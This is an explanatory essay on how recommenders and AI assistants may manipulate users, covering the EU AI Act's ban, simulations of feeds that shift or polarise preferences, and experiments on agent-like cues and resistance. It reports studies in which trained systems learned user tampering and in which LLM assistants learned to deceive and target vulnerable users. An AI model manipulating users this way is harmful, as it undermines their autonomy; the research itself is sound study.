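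| Case | Hidden influence | Indifference to reasons | Influence explained by function | Only people manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Only if the difficulty is hidden at sign-up | Yes | Yes, if it works by wearing people down | Yes, the company does |
| Feed | Only if someone meant to exploit viewers | Yes | Yes, if bypassing reflection partly explains what it shows | The engineer does, if reckless |
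| Disclosed default | No | Depends on why the shop chose it | Yes, if the shop keeps it because people don't think about it | The shop does, if it shows too little concern for customers |
| Biased adviser | No | Yes, if only sales determine the arguments | No | Probably not |

One subscriber may decide that saving €5 is not worth a 40-minute call, and keep paying. Having to call makes cancelling harder, but it doesn't bypass her reasoning. Another may intend to cancel but put off the call every month. For Pepp and colleagues, only the influence on the second subscriber could be manipulative. Klenk can object to the design in both cases because it gives neither subscriber a reason to value the service.

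The notice means the default's influence is no longer hidden, but a customer may read it and still leave the box ticked out of inertia. Whether that is manipulation depends on whether manipulation is wrong because it hides an influence or because it bypasses someone's judgement.

Klenk disagrees with Pepp and colleagues most clearly about the adviser, who closely resembles a lawyer in court choosing the arguments most likely to win. On Klenk's view, the lawyer is manipulating the judge if she cares only about winning. But it seems more natural to say that she isn't, because her arguments work by engaging the judge's reasoning and everyone knows which side she is on. The politician may seem worse than the lawyer because voters assume that she believes what she tells them. If so, concealment matters after all, though she is concealing her attitude to her own arguments.

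### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI without settling whether a machine can have intentions. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
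3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause a decision that people would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

The Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour. Lawmakers later added the reference to effects, as the think tank Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026). But the final text also contains the word "purposefully", which seems to make intention relevant again.

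The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, define purposefully manipulative techniques broadly, as those that are designed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy or that objectively aim to do so. No human needs to intend the manipulation. A system may learn to manipulate from examples in its training data, for which the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues, or by gaming human feedback. The Commission adds that the system itself may pursue the objective of distorting behaviour. The ban does not apply to incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

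One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that its provider built to support a healthy lifestyle, but that exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise excessively without rest or water. If serious injury is reasonably likely and the provider has not taken appropriate measures, the ban applies, even if the provider intended none of this.

This is close to the position of Pepp and colleagues. The system can manipulate, but the company that provides or uses it is liable. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

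Under *Recital 29*, which the European Commission publishes on its AI Act site, the ban does not require anyone to have intended significant harm. However, it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion comes from outside factors that the provider or deployer could not control or reasonably foresee. The recital also covers techniques that people are aware of but cannot resist, so a technique does not have to be covert. Common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law, for example in advertising, do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

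Most of the hard cases probably fall outside the ban. The subscription page may not use AI at all, and the extra cost of express delivery is hardly a significant harm. As for the biased adviser, the Future of Privacy Forum reads the guidelines as exempting systems that appeal to emotions but remain transparent and provide accurate information.

The feed is a less clear case. The Commission treats short-term, reversible effects as less significant unless they occur frequently, so one late night would not be enough. But it says psychological harm can accumulate, and mentions addictive behaviours and insomnia as possible results of addictive design. An authority would still have to show a plausible causal link between the feed's techniques, the impaired decisions and the harm.

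The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August that year. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur. A court could therefore read "purposefully" more strictly than the Commission does, and decide that the ban does not cover a feed whose engineers wanted only to increase watch time.

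## Formal models: how a recommender can learn to change its users

A feed designed only to increase watch time may end up changing what people want to watch. A change in what a user wants that is caused by what the system showed is called a preference shift. Computer scientists study how this could happen using small mathematical models and simulations in which a learning program recommends items to invented users. Most of this work does not address whether such a system manipulates anyone.

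### Recommendations as a series of decisions

A recommender can choose each item separately, by playing whichever clip has the highest predicted watch time. It can also learn which series of items earns the most in total. Computer scientists describe the second task as a Markov decision process, which has these parts:

- The state s is the situation before a recommendation, including what the user currently likes.
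- The action a is the item the system shows.
- The reward R is a number for the user's response, such as 1 for a click or the seconds watched.
- The transition gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the item. Any change in the user happens here.
- The horizon H is the number of recommendations over which the system adds up rewards.

A policy π is a rule for choosing an item in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest value of

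J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and the item at step t, and E is the average over chance, since the same policy can get different responses. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a click ten steps from now counts about a third as much as a click now. If H = 1 or γ = 0, only the immediate response counts, and the system is called myopic.

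Real software can observe what users do but not what they like. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, while the other clicked because he saw his friends in the cover photos. The software has identical records for both, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable for the user's interests. Recommendations can alter these interests, which affect later clicks. A program can exploit this connection without representing anyone's interests if it finds that certain early recommendations tend to precede more clicks later.

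### A user who can acquire a taste

Suppose a feed chooses between two topics. Topic A always earns a reward of 0.6. Topic B earns 0.4 at first and 0.1 more after each showing, up to 0.9, because the user comes to like it.

| Recommendations | Total if all are A | Total if all are B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

The feed does better with topic A over three steps, equally well with either topic over five, and better with B over six or more. Mixing the topics never does better than using the better one alone. Discounting works much like a shorter horizon, so if γ is below about 0.71, A remains the better choice even if the series never ends.

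The system makes the user like topic B, even though its objective includes only rewards, because the user then provides more of them.

The numbers do not show whether this is bad for her, because topic B could be chamber music or conspiracy theories. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) discusses a system that can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points the first time it exposes him to conspiracy theories, because he dislikes it, but gains 100 points each later time, because he now approves. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to keep exposing him. With the same numbers and a different story, the influence can seem welcome.

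They also prove a more general result for a user who has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the first. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the user changes than it ever could without the change, it has an incentive to cause the change when the horizon is long enough. A program may not discover this, however, because one that has tried topic B only once or twice has received only lower rewards.

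### A simulated feed that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard learning algorithm would find such a strategy. Their program makes 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing item and a 10% chance for each of the others. Whenever the program shows her a right-wing item, she becomes more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a maximum of 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing items in the same way, becoming more likely to click on right-wing ones. The rule is a simplified version of research findings suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

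The program used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much total reward will follow each action in each state. It trained on five types of user, from strong left to strong right, with a discount factor of γ = 0.999. Kasirzadeh and Evans then ran 10,000 test episodes for each type.

With left-wing users, the program mostly showed left-wing and centrist items in the first quarter of an episode, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing items, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it returned to left-wing items, which they now clicked on more often. It did the opposite with right-wing users. Centrists, whose preferences it could not usefully change, mostly received items they already liked.

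A rough calculation shows why this can increase total clicks. For the strong left user, each right-wing item gets 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing one, so showing seven loses about 2.1 clicks. If they raise her chance of clicking on left-wing items from 40% to 75%, the next fifteen left-wing items get 11.25 expected clicks instead of 6.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. In their definition, a program exploits user tampering if, in some state, it recommends something that the same training would not have led it to recommend in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. The definition doesn't require the user to be worse off.

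A much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stayed with whichever had done best. Some of its random choices also polarised users, but polarising them was not part of its strategy. A platform might therefore lose little reward by avoiding the tampering strategy. Training still produced that strategy in several repeated runs.

### Why a short horizon helps but guarantees nothing

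Making a recommender myopic, so that it doesn't plan ahead, may not stop it from changing a user's taste. In the example with two topics, a myopic system chooses A every time. But real systems also try items whose reward is uncertain. If three such trials happen to show topic B, the reward for showing B rises to 0.7, and the system shows B from then on. The user ends up with the same new taste as under a system that plans ahead.

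A short horizon can also encourage influence that a longer one would discourage. Clickbait gets clicks now but makes users trust the feed less later, and a myopic system does not account for that later effect. According to Carroll and colleagues (2024), avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

It can also be difficult to make a system myopic. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) designed a simple test in which a program plays a repeated game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next, so a program that maximizes only its current reward should not cooperate. They set γ, the weight given to future rewards, to 0 and ran Q-learning five times. In three of the runs, the program kept cooperating 80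 to 90% of the time.

The reason was a misleading correlation. The program usually repeated its previous move, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the benefit of having cooperated the move before. It credited that benefit to the current move. A feed could make the same mistake if it keeps showing a topic that its own earlier recommendations have made popular.

Selection between programs can have a similar effect. In population-based training, many copies of a program learn side by side, and the best performers regularly replace the worst. Even if each copy is myopic, selection favours those whose earlier choices made later success easier. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simulated news recommender whose users become more interested in any topic they see. With selection, the recommenders learned to predict clicks accurately in less time, and users' interests changed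 faster and further. A company that tests two versions of a feed for several weeks and keeps the one people view more may be selecting for influence on users in the same way.

Krueger and colleagues suggest moving each copy to a different set of users at every step, so it cannot benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

Commercial recommenders have also moved towards optimizing for longer-term engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest that rewards signs of later engagement, including use of the service beyond a person's established interests. The system improved engagement and retention in live tests, and Pinterest now uses it in several parts of the service. Users may be glad to take up new interests, but the tests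 did not measure whether their preferences changed or whether they welcomed the change.

### Penalising preference shifts

A company could try to predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before launching it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose using records of what earlier systems showed and what people chose to learn how users change. These records don't include preferences, so the method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. A neural network then estimates the preferences that would best explain the recorded choices and predicts how those preferences would change under a new recommender.

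They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. These users drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes are also more predictable in the simulation, so a recommender can perform better by pushing everyone towards those tastes.

To discourage this, the researchers changed the training objective. At each step, the system earns

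uₜ · xₜ + u₀ · xₜ + nₜ · xₜ

where xₜ describes the item the user chose, uₜ her current preferences, u₀ her initial preferences, and nₜ the preferences she would have had with a random recommender. Each product measures how well the item suits those preferences. An item therefore scores well only if it would also have suited the user without the recommender's influence.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random recommender |
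|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender was the most engaging, but its users would have gained nothing from its choices if they had kept their original tastes. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though a company might disagree. The high scores in the other two columns are less surprising, since the system trained on those measures.

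A company could not read its users' true preferences, so the more important test is whether the penalty works with estimated ones. When the researchers trained recommenders on the learned model of users, the penalised one still scored far higher on the true total of the three measures (15.52 against 3.36). The learned model ranked the two systems correctly, but it scored the unpenalised recommender at 7.17, more than twice its true score, which made it look much less harmful than it was.

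A penalty also discourages welcome changes. If a user would come to love chamber music only through the feed, a system that stays close to either baseline is less likely to introduce her to it.

### Leaving out the path through preferences

Another approach removes the incentive to change users' preferences without trying to hold those preferences in place. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a causal diagram to separate two effects of a recommendation. It can increase reward directly, because the user likes the item, or indirectly, by changing what she likes later. The proposed objective counts only the direct effect. The training process calculates each reward as if the user's preferences had developed in some default way, regardless of what the system showed her.

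In the example with two topics, suppose the default is that her preferences stay as they are. Topic B then counts as 0.4 every time, so ten showings score 4.0, and the system chooses A, which scores 6.0. If a friend gets her interested in B and its value to her rises to 0.7, the system can respond by showing B, but training does not reward it for causing such a change.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the news simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built. Users' interests drifted more slowly, and predictions stayed about as accurate. But the drift did not stop, because the simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see. Even a random recommender changed them somewhat.

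The method therefore protects people only if side effects that the system has no incentive to cause are unlikely to be harmful. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences might be fairly robust to such side effects, since people already encounter influences from many directions. They also describe a case where the method would fail. If the content that a user finds most interesting, given her current views, also radicalises her, then a system designed only to interest her would still radicalise her.

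Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the effect that the objective is meant to count. A researcher would need to know how a person would respond to one feed if she had the preferences that another feed would have given her. No experiment can put her in both situations, so designers must rely on simulation or further assumptions.

### Following users' stated wishes

A designer could instead ask people what they want and train the system to provide it. Their answers seem closer to the higher-order goals that Crook wants to protect. The viewer who wants to be asleep by 10:30 could say so, and the feed could stop offering clips at ten.

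Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a woman who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget this and order fast food. The assistant can follow her earlier wish or her current one, and the choice is difficult because there are reasons for each.

If engineers train the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, the problem gets worse. The assistant may learn that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more reliably than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up sincerely content with her diet, and says so when asked, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

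Serving a user's initial preferences has its own dangers. A therapy chatbot trained on what a patient approved of at the start might reinforce unhealthy thoughts that he would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate it if he became one. A system that served his original ambition would encourage him to write poetry, which would change his preferences, and would keep him at it however unhappy he became.

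A feed could let a viewer change her bedtime in the morning but not at ten in the evening. That would distinguish a considered change of mind from a momentary wish for another clip, but it would not show whether months of using the feed had led her to want a later bedtime.

### Which preferences are the user's own?

All these remedies need some set of preferences by which to judge what the system does. The choice can reverse the verdict. In the example, ten showings of topic A are worth 6.0 whichever preferences the designer uses, but the value of ten showings of topic B varies:

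| Preferences used to judge topic B | Value of ten showings |
|---|---|
| Those the user has at each step | 7.5 |
| Those she had at the start | 4.0 |
| Those she would have had if each item were chosen at random | about 6.2 |
| Those she has at the end | 9.0 |

Only her initial preferences favour topic A. If she has used feeds for three years, earlier recommendations have already shaped those preferences, so they are a less safe baseline than they seem, even though this system has not yet affected them. If the earlier recommendations gave her a taste for conspiracy videos, using this baseline counts the taste as her own and may help to preserve it.

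Random recommendations allow her to change, and Carroll and colleagues (2022) use them to approximate having no recommender. In the example, however, a random feed shows topic B about half the time, so she still acquires much of the taste for it, which is why B comes out slightly ahead. A random feed therefore influences her too, whereas without a feed she might have talked to friends, read a book or gone to bed.

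If the worry is influence, the preferences a user ends up with are the worst guide, because a system can change them so that she approves of whatever it did. Yet people often understand their interests better later. An adult can reasonably be glad that her parents made her learn the piano, even though the lessons shaped that opinion.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious one permits influence only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the user might come to have. In several of their examples, doing nothing is the only policy that meets this condition. A designer who wants a useful recommender will have to decide which of those sets of preferences should count most, and that decision can't be derived mathematically.

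### From simulated users to real ones

In each of these simulations, users change according to a rule the researchers wrote. The simulations show that learning algorithms can find and exploit such a rule, but not that real people follow it. If the reward for topic B never rose above 0.6, showing it would not be worthwhile however far ahead the algorithm planned, and a real viewer's response to B may be limited in this way.

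Most of the simulated users are also passive. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. Under certain conditions, the recommendations eventually stop affecting their opinions directly. But people will ignore a feed for that reason only if they suspect it is changing them, and Crook argues that they often don't.

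In his master's thesis, *Hidden Intentions Behind Recommender Systems*, Mondragón Briseño (2024) tried to quantify the effect of awareness by simulating a book recommender. The simulated readers' preferences changed by 9.79% when the system secretly prioritized certain books, by 4.01% when readers knew about it, and by 2.58% when the system prioritized no books. The gap depends on how he programmed readers to respond to what they know, so it illustrates but does not test the hypothesis that awareness protects people.

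More recent simulations use language models to play the users. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), a language model writes a psychological profile of each user from real records, then picks items from the recommender's lists, taking its earlier picks into account. This allows for more varied behaviour than a single equation. However, the changing preferences are model-generated text and may not match how real people's tastes change. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that, in simulators of this kind, a trait meant to control only how long a simulated user browses also affected what the user liked, which distorted measurements of satisfaction.

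Language models can also learn to influence users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained text assistants to maximise positive feedback from simulated users. The assistants reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the assistants learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. An average over all users could easily hide this, and, as with the simulated centrists, finding no effect on one group is weak evidence that another group is unaffected.

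Studying real users avoids invented rules but makes it hard to separate the causes of their behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses a field experiment that temporarily showed people more of one category of content. The recommender had rarely shown some of them this category, so it had little evidence of whether they would like it. The experiment supplied that evidence, and the recommender adjusted their feeds. If these people watch more of the category months later, they may have acquired a taste for it, or their feeds may now reflect a taste they already had. A researcher could tell the two apart by offering everyone the same fixed selection after the experiment and comparing what they choose.

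## Experiments on agent-like cues: when people see an agent, and whether they then resist

Most simulated users accept whatever the feed shows them, but real people sometimes resist. In condition four, Crook assumes that they resist more when they recognise an agent. Psychologists have tested parts of this assumption, mostly with robots and characters on screens. They know a good deal about what leads people to see an agent, but their results conflict on whether people then resist more.

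### What leads people to see an agent

In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short animated film in which two triangles and a circle moved around a box with a door. Almost everyone told a story about characters who chased, bullied or hid from one another, although the shapes had no faces, limbs or voices. *When robots appear to have a mind* (van der Woerdt and Haselager, 2019) describes this as the first empirical report on anthropomorphism. The shapes moved by themselves and seemed to respond to one another. Both cues are absent from a ranked list and nearly absent from autoplay.

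People also respond socially to things that don't move. In experiments by Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and colleagues, participants worked with ordinary computers that communicated in text. People rated a computer's performance more highly when they answered on that computer than when they answered on another computer or on paper, much as people are kinder to someone's face. Yet they denied that computers have feelings or deserve politeness. In a review published in 2000, Nass and Moon argued that a few cues, such as words and turn-taking, trigger social habits before people consider what they are dealing with. Researchers call this framework "computers are social actors". *How human are our machines?* (2025), a thesis at the University of Amsterdam, examines how far such frameworks still apply to modern social robots.

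The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that people are more likely to see human traits in something if it brings to mind what they know about people, if they feel a need to explain or predict its behaviour, or if they lack company. Only the first of these factors depends much on how the thing looks. A video feed has no face, but it is hard to predict, and someone watching alone may be readier to sense somebody behind it than someone watching with friends. Crook gives most of the weight to perceptible features, and so may underestimate how often people see an agent in a feed.

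Serena Marchesi and colleagues (2019) tested whether people adopt Dennett's intentional stance towards iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Participants saw short picture stories about the robot, each with two explanations of its behaviour. One mentioned what the robot wanted or believed, and the other its mechanism or programming. Participants moved a slider towards the explanation that seemed to fit better. On average they leaned slightly towards the mechanical explanations, though they preferred the mental ones for some stories. Unlike iCub, a feed has no face, hands or moving eyes, so people probably lean further towards mechanical explanations for it, which supports Crook's claim that they tend not to recognise it as an agent. However, the slider measures considered judgement, which may not match how people behave. The participants who were polite to a computer would probably have given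 mechanical explanations too.

### The minds people ascribe to language models

Text assistants have no bodies, but many people credit them with some inner life. In a 2024 study, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed a representative US sample. A majority ascribed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and more frequent users ascribed more, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) reports that most participants said ChatGPT was conscious, which is a stronger claim, because someone who ascribes a slight degree of experience to ChatGPT may not mean that it is conscious.

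These surveys also provide little evidence about agency. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds often separate experience, the capacity to feel, from agency, the capacity to plan and act. Most people would say a newborn baby can feel a lot but can barely plan. A user could likewise believe that ChatGPT has feelings without suspecting that it is trying to get her to do anything.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, asked about a wider range of capacities. They made three videos, each under five minutes long and based on one of Dennett's three stances. The "machine" video explained how language models generate text, the "tool" video explained which tasks they suit, and the "companion" video presented them as possible social partners with intentions. They assigned 470 US adults without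 specialist knowledge to watch one of the videos or none. Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

People who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos affected trust and general feelings about the models, but not beliefs about their mental capacities. A few minutes of description can therefore make a system seem more like an agent without any change to its interface.

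Nine months later, Chen and colleagues replicated this result with 604 people, who also looked up facts with the help of answers from a language model. People who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. This doesn't fit well with Crook's argument, which would lead us to expect more care from people who had just heard that the model has intentions. But the companion in the video was friendly, and an inconsistent answer is a mistake rather than an attempt to steer people. Knowing how the machine works may help people catch mistakes more than suspecting its motives does.

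### The same advice with and without a robot

Condition four requires an experiment that applies the same influence with and without agent-like cues. The psychologists Roubroeks, Ham and Midden published one in 2011. In their online experiment, participants read advice on how to save energy when using a washing machine. Each participant read the text alone, beside a still picture of a robot, or beside a short film clip of the same robot.

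The researchers wanted to know how much reactance the advice provoked. Reactance is the anger and counter-arguing that people show when they feel their freedom to choose is threatened. Psychologists usually measure it by asking people how much a message irritated them and by counting the hostile thoughts they list. The researchers reasoned that social cues would increase reactance because people resist a social partner more than they resist a text.

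Participants reported more reactance when the same advice came with a picture or film of the robot than when they read the text alone, so the content of the advice cannot explain the difference. The robot didn't have to move to have this effect, because the still picture also increased reactance.

This experiment is the best direct support for the idea that people resist less when they see no agent. However, it left out an important comparison, a version that paired the advice with a picture of something that isn't an agent, such as the washing machine. Some participants may have been irritated because they found the robot childish or wondered why it was telling them about laundry, not because they saw an agent. More irritation also doesn't necessarily mean that people will use more energy.

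In a laboratory study, *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* (2018), the engineer Aimi Ghazali and colleagues, including Ham, compared an artificial adviser that was not a robot with two robots. One robot had a human-like face, spoke and blinked. The other also moved its head, changed its expression and put emotion into its voice. The results suggested that more social cues cause more reactance, particularly when the user feels involved in the task. If reactance depends on involvement, a tired viewer letting clips run may show little of it, whatever the feed looks like.

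An earlier experiment from the same group, *The Influence of Social Cues and Controlling Language* (2017), measured what people thought of the advisers. During a game, an adviser tried to get participants to change their choices. The adviser was either text alone, a robot with elementary social cues or a robot with advanced ones. Participants chose the robot with advanced cues as the most expert adviser, but the text as the most trusted. Crook would expect people to trust the least agent-like adviser most, as they did here. But a robot that seems more expert may persuade people more even if they trust it less.

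In another experiment by Ghazali and colleagues, however, direct, commanding dietary advice provoked more reactance as text than when it came from a robot with non-verbal cues (described in *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026). Cox and colleagues add that this result may not hold for every topic, since Roubroeks, Ham and Midden found the opposite with advice on saving energy.

### When people do what the robot asks

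People can be irritated by a robot and still do what it asks, so reactance is an incomplete measure of resistance. *The Illusion of Agency* (Midden and Ham, 2012) measured behaviour. Participants did tasks on a washing machine and received feedback on their energy use. Some got it from a robot, which might say, "Your energy consumption is too high", while others got factual feedback without a social element. Participants used less energy when the feedback came from the robot.

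Midden and Ham also varied whether they described the robot to participants as an avatar that a human controlled, a robot that controlled its own feedback, or a robot that gave only random feedback. Participants rated the random-feedback robot lowest on agency, but the descriptions made no difference to how much energy they used.

Participants gave in more to the robot than to factual feedback, though one might expect them to give in less if people protect their goals against a recognised agent. But most participants probably had no objection to saving energy, so they had little to protect. The comparison is also imperfect because the robot's "too high" was a judgement, which the factual feedback didn't include. A written message with the same judgement might have worked as well as the robot.

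The finding about the three descriptions is more informative for Crook's policy proposal. Participants' explicit beliefs about the robot's agency did not affect their behaviour. Perhaps they reacted automatically to the robot's face and speech, as Nass and Moon would predict. If so, telling users that a feed is partly an agent might not change how long they watch.

Other human-like cues can increase compliance too. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment with thousands of users in which a voice agent that used interjections and filler words such as "um" got more engagement and compliance than one that did not. These words add no argument for complying, so the most likely explanation is that they made the agent seem more human or more considerate.

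Conversation itself may have a similar effect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a conversation with a language model was far more likely to sway people than static hints were. A conversation has more agent-like cues than a hint, but it also lets the model answer objections, so either or both could explain the difference.

Conversations with the model were also more persuasive than conversations with other participants. Humans are the clearest example of agents, so this could mean that people are more guarded with agents, but it could equally mean that the model wrote better arguments. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. The people who resisted best scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking things through. They could bring that habit to any message, whether or not they saw an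 agent behind it.

### Why a face can both annoy and persuade

Even minimal social cues make people more likely to ascribe human traits to a technology, which can make it more persuasive, according to *Ambiguous Agents*. The same cues can make an instruction feel like pressure from somebody. A simple formula shows how the two effects might combine. Suppose that a face adds a percentage points to compliance because people like and attend to it, and removes r × t points because of reactance. Here t, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the message threatens the user's freedom. The net effect of the face is

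a − r × t

In an invented example with a = 6 and r = 15, a face raises compliance by 6 points for a message with no threat (t = 0), makes no difference at t = 0.4, and lowers compliance by 9 points for a blunt order (t = 1). Several experiments support the idea that whether people resist depends largely on how much threat they feel.

Cox and colleagues varied the wording of a chatbot's advice in a study with 158 people. Participants imagined that they were about to do something inadvisable, such as ordering a burger, fries and a coke. A direct chatbot told them they should not. A polite one asked whether they had considered a lighter meal, and a third let its disapproval slip out and then corrected itself. The direct chatbot provoked the most anger and the least willingness to change. Politeness was generally the most persuasive style, although participants found it boring. They found the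 chatbot with the slips more human-like, and its persuasiveness fell between that of the other two. How human a chatbot seemed was therefore a poor predictor of how much people resisted it.

*The Dominant Robot* (Roubroeks, Ham and Midden, 2010) found that a threatening robot causes reactance especially when its goals differ from the user's. This is encouraging for Crook, since condition four concerns systems that work against the user. But unlike a feed, the robot announced its demands.

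People's responses to an agent also depend on how much power they feel they have over it. In *Can the Internet of Things Persuade Me?*, people controlled household devices through an app with an animated agent, presented as either a servant or a companion. Both versions were agents, but participants felt more power over the servant. They therefore felt less threat to their freedom, and the servant persuaded them more. The difference in felt power appeared when the agent ran a whole smart home, but not when it ran only a fridge.

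Appearance can also lower resistance. Another study by Ghazali and colleagues, *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction*, found that people felt less anger towards a robot with a trustworthy-looking face. Giving a reason for an error can help too. *Don’t touch that dial*, a study of smart thermostats, cites an experiment in which a voice-controlled television made mistakes, and people showed less reactance when it also displayed what it had misheard.

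The formula oversimplifies by treating the threat as a property of the message alone. In the dietary experiment, the robot's non-verbal cues may have softened an order that seemed harsh in writing. A designer can choose cues that both raise a and reduce t.

For a video feed, t is already close to zero, because the feed plays another clip without any instruction to stay up, and the viewer can stop it with one tap. If the formula is roughly right, adding a friendly face would make the feed more persuasive without provoking much resistance. Placani's evidence on trust suggests the same outcome, which is the opposite of what condition four requires.

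### Changing only the name

Studies of terminology change only the system's name, which avoids many of the problems with pictures and voices. Langer and colleagues compared terms such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". They measured what properties, such as complexity, people thought a system had, and how people evaluated it when it made decisions about others. Tech Monitor reported that people rated "artificial intelligence" as less trustworthy and less fair than the alternatives, and "statistical model" as the most trustworthy and fairest. The task a system performed mattered more than its name.

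If "artificial intelligence" sounds more like an agent than "statistical model" does, this result fits Crook's argument. Candrian and Scherer found that after an error, people trusted "AI" more than an "algorithmic system", which seems to conflict with that argument. They explain that people see AI as complex and able to learn, and an algorithmic system as following simpler rules. The two results are compatible, because someone might forgive a learner's first mistake and still be wary of its motives. Neither study measured whether people protected their own goals.

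A preregistered experiment with 568 people came closer to measuring behaviour. It compared advice from an "algorithm" with advice from a "chatbot", on predicting stock prices and on judging romantic attraction. The outcome was the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

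If someone first guesses a share price of 100, sees a prediction of 140 and settles on 120, the weight given to the prediction is 0.5. On both tasks, people followed the "algorithm" more than the "chatbot". A chatbot seems more like an agent because people talk to it, so this result also fits the idea that people are less guarded with systems that seem less like agents. Another possible explanation is that many people have used chatbots that could not answer a simple question, and so expect little from them.

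*Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions* examined systems without faces, such as social media filters and navigation, and varied whether participants knew that AI was involved and whether they received an explanation. Neither had a detectable effect on reactance. Without an explanation, average reactance was 2.75 among people who were unaware of the AI and 2.91 among those who were aware. With an explanation, the averages were 2.86 and 2.84, respectively.

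The kind of system made more difference. Reactance was 0.27 points above average for social media filters and 0.26 points below average for navigation advice. Most people ask a navigation system for help getting somewhere, whereas a social media filter decides what they see without their asking. This suggests that people object to some systems without agent-like cues, and that their objections depend more on what the system does to them than on whether they think of it as AI.

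### Keeping a language model's arguments constant

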